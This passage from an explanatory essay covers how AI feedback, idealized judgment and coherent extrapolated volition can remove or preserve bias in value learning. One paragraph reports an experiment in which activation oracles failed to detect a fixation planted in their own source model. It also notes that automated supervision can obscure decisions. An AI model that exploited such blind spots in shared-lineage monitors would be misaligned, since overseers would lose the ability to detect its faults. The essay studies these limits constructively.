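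The repeated rewriting in Constitutional AI gives some evidence of what happens in practice, within one generation. Bai and colleagues scored each version of an answer with reward models trained on human choices. Harmlessness scores rose with every rewrite, so repetition did keep moving the answers toward the principles. Helpfulness scores fell, a side effect not mentioned in the principles. But the first rewrite made most of the difference, unlike in the example above, where every round has the same effect on the odds. A habit can also grow without any reward for it, as the use of emojis did in the answers of Meta's chatbot.

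Subliminal learning suggests that a trait can weaken as it passes from one model to another. The teacher had explicit instructions to love dolphins and think about them all the time, yet its student's preference for them rose by only 19 points. If that student taught another, it would probably have less to pass on, though neither Gisler and colleagues nor Nief and colleagues trained a second generation. Whether a bias grows or fades therefore depends on whether something rewards it again in each round. A judge that favors warm answers rewards them every round, but nothing rewards the teacher's trait again when a student only copies its numbers.

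### What AI feedback improves

Unlike paid raters, models don't tire, hurry to meet a quota or suffer from reading abuse all day, so errors caused by these conditions should disappear. Bai and colleagues also note that the method could spare people the unpleasant work of provoking a model into harmful answers.

Written principles are easier to examine than ratings, because anyone can read 16 principles and object to one of them, while tens of thousands of comparisons are too many for a person to read and summarise what a model would learn from them. If a principle is mistaken, the developer can rewrite it and have the model judge everything again, without hiring people to redo the ratings.

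Developers can also test a judge for bias quickly. They can change the name at the end of an answer, the order of two answers or the label that shows who wrote them, and see whether the verdict changes, as Joe Collier did with the admissions program at St George's. Suppose a judge has a bias of 0.1 in log-odds towards one group's names, so it picks them 52.5% of the time when everything else is equal. In 10,000 comparisons, chance would typically move that figure by only half a point, so the bias would be clear. A model can make these comparisons overnight, while people would need almost 1,700 hours at the ten minutes per comparison that WebGPT's contractors took.

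The bias may still be hard to remove once it is found. Instructing models not to discriminate did not work in the realistic hiring tests, and a new principle might fail too. But the developer can repeat the test after each attempted correction, which is rarely practical with a changing group of raters.

### When AI feedback hides a bias

Replacing human raters with a model is most likely to reduce inherited bias when the bias comes from the raters or their working conditions and a clear principle covers the case. For example, a rater may be prejudiced by the name attached to an answer, and a rule against this is easy to state and check.

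The benefit is much smaller if the judge learned the same fault. Suppose most raters think that a mother should give up work when a child is ill, and most of the judge's training text reflects the same belief. The judge may agree with the raters almost perfectly and give the same verdict every time. The developer could mistake that consistency for evidence of quality. A test that swapped "mother" and "father" would reveal the bias, but someone would have to think of running it.

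Using a related model as an inspector may not help. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are models trained to read the internal activity of other models. The researchers gave one version of the open model OLMo 2 a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation but detected the other one. The fixations were artificial, and reading internal activity is different from judging answers, but the result is still a reason to choose an inspector that does not share the training history of the model it inspects.

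AI feedback can also conceal disagreement. When people are divided, as they may be over moving a parent into a care home, an AI judge that picks the same side every time omits the minority view, which a panel of raters would at least partly record. The probabilities that Anthropic used as labels could preserve some doubt, but they measure the model's uncertainty, which may not match how divided people are.

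Bai and colleagues acknowledge that automating supervision may obscure how decisions are made, and that developers who need less human feedback may release systems that people have not observed enough. One precaution is to have people, including some from groups that the principles affect, keep rating a random sample of the cases, and to investigate where they disagree with the judge. This would catch a bias the judge had developed on its own, such as favoring its own prose, but not the assumption about mothers if those people shared it.

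## Coherent extrapolated volition: learning from idealized people

A trusted panel or a written principle can correct biased ratings only if the people behind it don't share the bias. Idealization is meant to avoid this limitation by having the system learn from the judgments people would make if they knew more, had longer to think or were free of motives they regret.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the best-known version for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He was asking what goal to give an AI powerful enough to reshape the world.

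### From what Fred asks for to what humanity would want

The essay's simplest example has two boxes, one with a diamond inside. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose if something about him changed, in this case if he knew where the diamond was.

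Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to all of humanity. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Knowing more would correct mistakes like Fred's. Thinking faster would give people the conclusions they would otherwise reach after another week on a problem. Growing up together would include the ways people change their views by living and arguing with others, which extrapolating each person alone would miss.

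Coherent extrapolated volition relies mainly on people's wish to be better to filter out their prejudice and hatred. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and claims that Steve is a danger to others. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve and invented the reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is Fred's decision but not his volition. Fred's own standards, rather than those of the AI's designers, rule it out.

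The AI then looks for agreement among billions of extrapolated people. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of them might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky describes three reasons to give an extrapolated wish less weight. "Spread" means that the AI can't predict which of several views a person would reach. "Muddle" means that the person contradicts himself, like someone who would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might need years of argument to accept some other conclusions and might never understand others.

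These discounts apply more to requests than to warnings. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can understand today. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When the extrapolation becomes too uncertain, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

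Yudkowsky meant all this as a starting point. The extrapolated people could replace the procedure or decide they want no such AI. The essay records where Yudkowsky changed his mind while writing it, including his doubts about whether the weighting rules belong in the first version.

### Older theories of idealized judgment

Philosophers had long used idealized judgments to explain what makes something good or right. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces one group of theories to John Stuart Mill, who compared two options by asking which a person fully acquainted with both would prefer. Richard Brandt later asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton held that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. He included this extra step because the two versions can need different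 things. For example, a fully informed traveller has no use for a map but would want his lost, actual self to have one.

These theories concern what is good for one person, while Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, published in 1952, concerns right and wrong. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experiences and has no favourites. In Firth's theory, an act is right if this observer would approve of it. Unlike the informed Fred, the observer isn't a version of any particular person, so its verdicts don't start from the desires of the person it judges.

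John Rawls's reflective equilibrium is a method people can actually attempt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. A person starts from her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain. She looks for principles that would explain them, and whenever a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one of them, until her principles and judgments all agree. For example, a manager may believe that everyone deserves an equal chance at a job and also see no harm in hiring her staff's relatives. She has to either accept that hiring them is wrong or weaken the principle.

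In the narrow form of the method, she makes only small changes to her first judgments. In the wide form, she considers as many principles and arguments as she can, along with findings from psychology and other sciences, and may end up with very different judgments. Under coherent extrapolated volition, a machine would predict what everyone would conclude through something like the wide form.

### What idealization removes

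Some of the faults in the restaurant reviews described earlier would disappear easily. The tired mother would restore her star after a night's sleep, and the steak-eater would do the same once he learned the truth about searing. The rival café owner's dishonest rating would go too, because the AI would use his real opinion of the food instead of what he wrote. But he does want the restaurant to fail, and no fact would prove that wish wrong, so the AI would have to weigh it against what everyone else wants.

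Prejudice is harder to remove. In an invented example, two landlords, Martin and Philip, refuse foreign tenants, and both are 80% sure that foreigners are less likely to pay the rent. Martin believes this because he read it in a newspaper, while Philip despises foreigners and believes it because it suits him. Both then read several independent reports that foreign tenants pay as reliably as others.

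Martin thinks such a report is four times as likely if the tenants are reliable as if they aren't, so each one divides his odds that they're unreliable by four. Philip assumes the reports come from friends of the foreigners who would write the same thing either way, so the reports don't change his odds. If his contempt goes further, he may think favourable reports are slightly more common when there is something to hide. In the last column of the table, he considers them 1.25 times as likely if the tenants are unreliable.

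| Favourable reports read | Martin's confidence that foreigners pay less reliably | Philip's, if he dismisses the reports | Philip's, if the reports make him suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 83% |
| 3 | 6% | 80% | 89% |
| 10 | Below 0.001% | 80% | 97% |

Philip makes no arithmetic mistakes, so thinking faster would not help him. He and Martin update their beliefs by the same rule and differ only in how much they trust the source. More evidence of the same kind either leaves Philip's prejudice unchanged or strengthens it.

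An AI could skip the reports and give the idealized Philip the true payment rates as a fact he can't doubt. That would settle the question of rent, but contempt also affects judgments that can't be checked against records, such as whether a tenant's tone was rude, or whether a late payment was due to bad luck or bad character. The informed Philip might drop his argument about rent and still turn the same people away because he finds them rude.

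The result depends on the kind of person he wants to be. If he is ashamed of his contempt, the AI can discount it, as it discounts Fred's hatred. But if he is proud of it and sees his occasional sympathy for a foreign family as weakness, then making him more like the person he wishes to be removes the sympathy.

A value that someone has planted in people can survive idealization in the same way. A man taught by propaganda to hate a minority might give up the hatred when he learns who wrote the propaganda and why. But a man raised in a movement that treats doubt as betrayal might learn exactly how it persuaded him and feel grateful. A milder example is the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and still rated those conversations highly. Idealizing these users would require correcting their beliefs before asking what they approved of.

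### The learner of 1930 again

With idealization, the value learner imagined for 1930 could question the advice that people of different races should not marry. Talkie's reason was that such marriages fail. Fully informed people of 1930 would know how couples fared in places where neither the law nor the neighbours punished them, and those who objected only out of concern for the couple might change their minds. Reflective equilibrium would give people of the time some further reason to reconsider if they shared talkie's inconsistency about equality, since careful reflection should expose it.

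They could still have removed the inconsistency by deciding that equality was never meant to cover marriage. The method requires the principle and the judgment to be consistent, but it doesn't determine which one to revise.

The learner would also have had to get the missing information from published sources. Many universities in 1930 taught eugenics as a science. A learner that relied on their textbooks would have given its idealized people false claims that supported the prejudice, and its prediction of what they would conclude would have looked better founded than the raters' own opinions.

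The result would also have been hard to check. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before the AI acts. The essay illustrates the risk by imagining how people in the America of 1800 would react to the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolishing slavery had been a mistake. A Last Judge from 1930 might therefore have switched off a learner because it had reached a better answer than its makers, but without a judge, nobody would have stopped a learner that had reached a worse one. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a finished design would need a Last Judge.

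### Starting from bad judgments

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pointed out in 2010 that someone could sincerely hold, as a considered judgment, that killing people at random is a moral duty. This person might be calm and well informed, have nothing to gain, and build a consistent set of principles around the belief. *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium* (Ellis and McBrayer, 2019) describes the general problem as "garbage-in, garbage-out".

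Screening the starting judgments helps only a little. Rawls's conditions exclude judgments that people make in fear or for gain, but *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes this filter as undemanding because it often leaves contradictory judgments in place. A stricter filter would exclude every unjustified belief, but whoever applied it would already need to know which beliefs are unjustified. Many defenders of reflective equilibrium therefore prefer to let doubtful judgments in and rely on later arguments to filter them. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues against selecting the judgments beforehand.

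Screening can also remove judgments worth keeping. Rawls suggested discarding judgments in which people have little confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a person on the far right who still feels some pull towards equality and liberty but is unsure of it. Rawls's rule would discard those judgments, although they might have led this person to change.

The believer in random killing may not discredit the method. The encyclopedia compares him to a scientist so committed to creationism that following scientific procedure doesn't help. It also quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argues that we can grant that someone has reflected conscientiously without accepting that the conclusions are justified. We can look at where that person's path diverged from ours and ask who made the better choice. A philosopher can do this because she has views of her own, but a value learner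 that is supposed to get its standards from people has to find a reason to disregard the believer in random killing in other people or in its designers.

Yudkowsky considers a blunter version of this objection, that most people are too nasty for their extrapolated wishes to be any better. He replies that anyone who condemns humanity is using a human standard, which the AI would also extrapolate. A fault that everyone shares can therefore be corrected if most people also hold a standard that condemns it, as Fred does. Averaging people's ratings can't correct it, because the ratings reflect the fault but not people's regret about it.

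The reply depends on enough people holding such a standard. Yudkowsky accepts that if only 20% of people cared about kindness, even after extrapolation, the other 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them. He still refuses to write a list of protected rights into the AI, because whoever writes the list decides for everyone else. He also expects that at least three of any ten rights on such a list would be wrong. He would let the programmers stop the process but not direct it.

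### Why idealize at all

David Enoch, in a 2005 paper that Sobel discusses at length, asks what justifies idealizing people's wishes. It makes sense to clean a watch and charge its battery because there is a correct time that the watch may fail to show. If the time were whatever your watch read, you would have no reason to repair it. Enoch argues that the same goes for values. If there are independent facts about what is good, idealized wishes may be a useful guide to them, but the wishes don't make things good. If there are no such facts and a person's wishes decide what is good, it is hard to see why his actual wishes shouldn't count as they are.

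Sobel replies with the example of testing which ice cream a person likes best. A careful tester has people rinse their mouths between flavours, varies the order, and makes sure they are equally hungry each time. The best flavour for a person depends only on what that person likes, yet this test is clearly better than asking someone who has just brushed his teeth, because the person responds to what the ice cream really tastes like. In the same way, with information, a person's wish is a response to the option as it really is.

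This is a good reason to give Martin the payment records. It doesn't obviously justify weakening Fred's hatred, since Fred may fully understand what killing Steve would be like. To discount the hatred, the AI has to rely on Fred's wish to be different, and there are many ways to work out what follows from such a wish.

### One person, many idealizations

Suppose Clara, a young woman, could spend the next five years in a convent or at a trading firm. The convent would lead her to value silence and pity traders, while the firm would lead her to value risk and think that nuns waste their lives. Either way, she would have experience that she lacks today and would approve of how she got it. Giving her both experiences would not settle which values an idealized Clara would have, because the first might determine how she responds to the second. Giving her every relevant experience would require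 a mind so much larger than a human one that today's Clara might not understand anything it wanted.

Someone therefore has to choose a procedure. If the designers choose, their own values affect the result. If the choice is based on Clara's present wishes, it depends on the same wishes that need correcting. Philip, for example, would reject any procedure that might weaken his contempt. If Clara's idealized self is supposed to choose, the AI already needs a procedure to find out who that is.

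Yudkowsky builds the last option into his proposal, which asks the AI to extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated. He accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and finds this tolerable if the result is a good place to live. But people would also need a standard for judging whether it is good. Rawls also accepted that the course of someone's reflection might affect where it ends, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Scanlon thinks two conflicting sets of principles can sometimes be equally justified. Philosophers can leave such a conflict unresolved, but an AI deciding on Clara's loan has to either approve or refuse it.

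One cautious response is to run many idealization procedures and act only where they agree. If Clara would want her sister to be safe after the convent, the trading firm and every other procedure the AI runs, the AI can rely on that wish. It would leave Clara to choose her own career, where the procedures disagree. This reduces the influence of any single procedure, but the AI would also treat a prejudice that survived all of them as one of her most dependable values.

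Even a single, agreed procedure might produce an idealized person who can't speak for the actual one. Sobel and the philosopher Connie Rosati raised versions of this problem in separate papers in 1994 and 1995. For a villager who has never imagined leaving home, not knowing the alternatives is part of what her life is like. Someone who vividly remembers a hundred other lives can't experience hers from the inside, so no single mind can compare them all. Taking in so much information might also change a person's character until her new preferences have little authority over her former self.

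Railton's version helps here, because the informed Clara only advises and does not choose for herself. But she may find her former self's pleasures as dull as an adult finds a toddler's games, and so advise badly. Yudkowsky's discount for distance is another partial answer, since it gives less weight to conclusions that people can't yet understand. But the moral corrections people need most may also be distant, and the discount would give them less weight too. In 1800, few Americans would have accepted votes for women and for people of every race without a great deal of argument.

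### Judgment in unfamiliar conditions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote several of the posts listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page, doubts that human judgment is reliable in such unusual conditions. An image-recognition program can do well on pictures like those it trained on and fail absurdly on others. Human moral reactions likewise developed under a narrow range of conditions and may be close to random outside them.

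If creatures evolved in a computer game and seemed to be conscious, it would be unclear whether switching the game off was wrong. Leaving it on might also be wrong, since the computer might do far more good in other ways. Some wrong arguments may also persuade almost anyone, as the success of cults suggests. An AI that tried to improve people by exposing them to millions of arguments could easily come across a few of these. A simulated person who has been thinking for a thousand years is also in a stranger position than anyone who has ever made a moral judgment.

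One reply is that idealized people could control what happens to them. They could start in safe, familiar surroundings, with friends to talk to and no urgent needs, and decide which experiences would improve their judgment and when they were ready for them. Someone who thought she couldn't judge welfare policy without having been poor could choose to live in poverty for a year and then take time to recover. Real people seldom get such a choice, and new technology may force strange decisions on them before they are ready.

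The reply deals with experiences that come too soon or from someone else, but it leaves the first choices to people who have not yet improved. If Philip could choose his experiences freely, he would probably avoid foreigners. People may also avoid an experience because it is terrible, even if it would improve their judgment. The journalist Christopher Hitchens doubted that waterboarding was torture, underwent it in 2008, and concluded that it was. He already knew that it was extremely unpleasant, so he did not change his mind by learning an ordinary fact. An idealized person who sensibly declined to be waterboarded would have to advise real people without that experience.

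Long reflection has dangers of its own. A man may conclude after long reasoning that a better society requires the death of a whole class of people, and his horror may be all that stops him from acting on it. Treating his theory as a better guide than his horror would remove that restraint. But gut reactions are also unreliable in unfamiliar cases, so neither reasoning nor gut reactions can always overrule the other. When they conflict, the safest course is often to wait, as Yudkowsky's AI would when it can't predict what people want.

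### Values that evolution explains

People who knew more would also know where their values came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what this would mean for an AI that learns from them. They begin with the example of a pill that makes people believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns that he took the pill no longer has a reason to hold the belief, though he shouldn't conclude that it is false. Similar reasoning underlies evolutionary debunking arguments about values. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, so if it gave us a value, our having that value is no evidence that the value is correct.

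Some of these arguments apply to all moral beliefs, and others only to a few, such as beliefs that favor retribution or our own species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Singer used one against a common reaction to the trolley problem. Many people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing others, but accept diverting the trolley so that it kills one person instead. Singer thinks people react differently because our ancestors long faced violence at close quarters, while killing with a switch is recent, a difference he considers morally unimportant.

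These arguments are controversial, and Dale and Saad do not assume that they succeed. They argue that idealization makes the result depend on the arguments. Suppose that moral truth is whatever people would settle on after reflection with full information, and take someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If learning how the belief evolved would lead this person's informed self to drop it, then facts about evolution count as evidence against the belief.

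The arguments could also change whose wishes count. People whose preferences rest entirely on hostility to outsiders might lose their influence on the result. If an evolved bias would lead people to ignore the preferences of conscious computer programs, those preferences might have to be included.

An AI could easily take this too far. Dale and Saad give the example of an AI that learns to reject favouritism towards its makers' species because it stems from tribal instincts, and then rejects the importance of friends and family for the same reason. Philip's contempt for foreigners and a mother's love for her child probably both owe something to evolution, so an AI can't decide whether to keep a value from its origin alone. Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little, because people can correct that mistake later, while a powerful AI that wrongly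 changed its values could do permanent damage. This caution also leaves prejudices in place until they are corrected.

They propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In their illustration, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. The researchers would give the copies invented evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against could block the killing.

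The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each wrongly agreed to the killing 10% of the time, all three would agree once in a thousand votes if their mistakes were independent, but once in ten if they all had the same fault. Copies of one model playing different characters may well be closer to the second case. Even the judges on Kohli's panel, who came from seven model families, shared many of their mistakes. Dale and Saad also recognise that the design suits only situations in which doing nothing is fairly safe, which rules out driving on a motorway.

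### What reflection changes in practice

If reflection removes bias, professional philosophers should show less of it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in a 2015 study, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosophers' judgments varied with the order of the cases and how the researchers described them, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced these effects.

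This is discouraging because the philosophers themselves would consider the order of two examples irrelevant. A defender of reflective equilibrium can reply that people should take psychology into account, so someone who learns about order effects can allow for them. But you can know that order affects people in general without knowing what you would have thought if you had read the cases in the opposite order. A researcher can deal with the problem more simply by varying the order between participants and averaging the results, as in the ice cream test.

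Time to think sometimes reduces bias. In one test from the film experiments described earlier, people favoured their own group more when they were hurried, but in the other test they did not. The participants were choosing films, not examining their own prejudices, so the results are weak evidence about deliberate self-criticism.

Language models can criticise and revise their own answers, as in Constitutional AI. But in that case the model revised its answers to better fit a standard that people had given it, which is different from discovering that the standard is wrong.

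A model that holds the right principle may not apply it, either. In the realistic hiring tests, models discriminated even after being told not to. An idealized Philip might likewise sincerely endorse fair treatment and still find foreign applicants a little less suitable.

### Predicting judgments that nobody has made

An AI that learns from idealized people has to predict them using only data from people as they are. Yudkowsky imagines the AI using a detailed model of each person's mind to work out what that person would think after gaining new knowledge, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty years. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the AI to predict individuals exactly, but hopes it could make broad predictions, for example by concluding with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. Prediction also has an ethical limit, because a simulation detailed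 enough to be accurate might itself be a conscious person.

We can't infer people's idealized judgments from their actual ones alone. Philip's refusals don't show whether an idealized Philip would still refuse, just as votes alone don't reveal a bias that all raters share. Good examples to learn from are also scarce, as Dale and Saad show for evolutionary debunking arguments. A model that learns by imitation would need to see people responding well to such arguments, but experts disagree about what a good response is. Methods that infer goals from behaviour or train on raters' feedback face the same lack of agreed examples.

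Small errors also add up over a long extrapolation. Suppose a person's final view depends on 20 changes of mind, and the AI predicts each of them correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole sequence right only 36% of the time.

Developers can at least test the short steps. They could show the payment records to a random half of a thousand landlords, ask all of them whether they would accept foreign tenants, and compare each group's answers with the AI's predictions. This would show how well the AI predicts the effect of one piece of information on real people. Nobody can run such an experiment on fifty years of moral growth, and an AI that is right about people like Martin, who change their minds quickly, may be wrong about everyone else.

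Predictions that can't be checked are easy to abuse. Yudkowsky warns against using extrapolation on other people in everyday life, because humans are bad at it and too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know that person's volition better than they do. An AI company could likewise defend an unpopular answer by saying that its users would agree if they knew more.

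The company would be more honest if it showed people the information and asked them again. Martin would change his answer, and the company could use the new one. Philip would give the same answer as before, and the company would have to decide whether to train on it.
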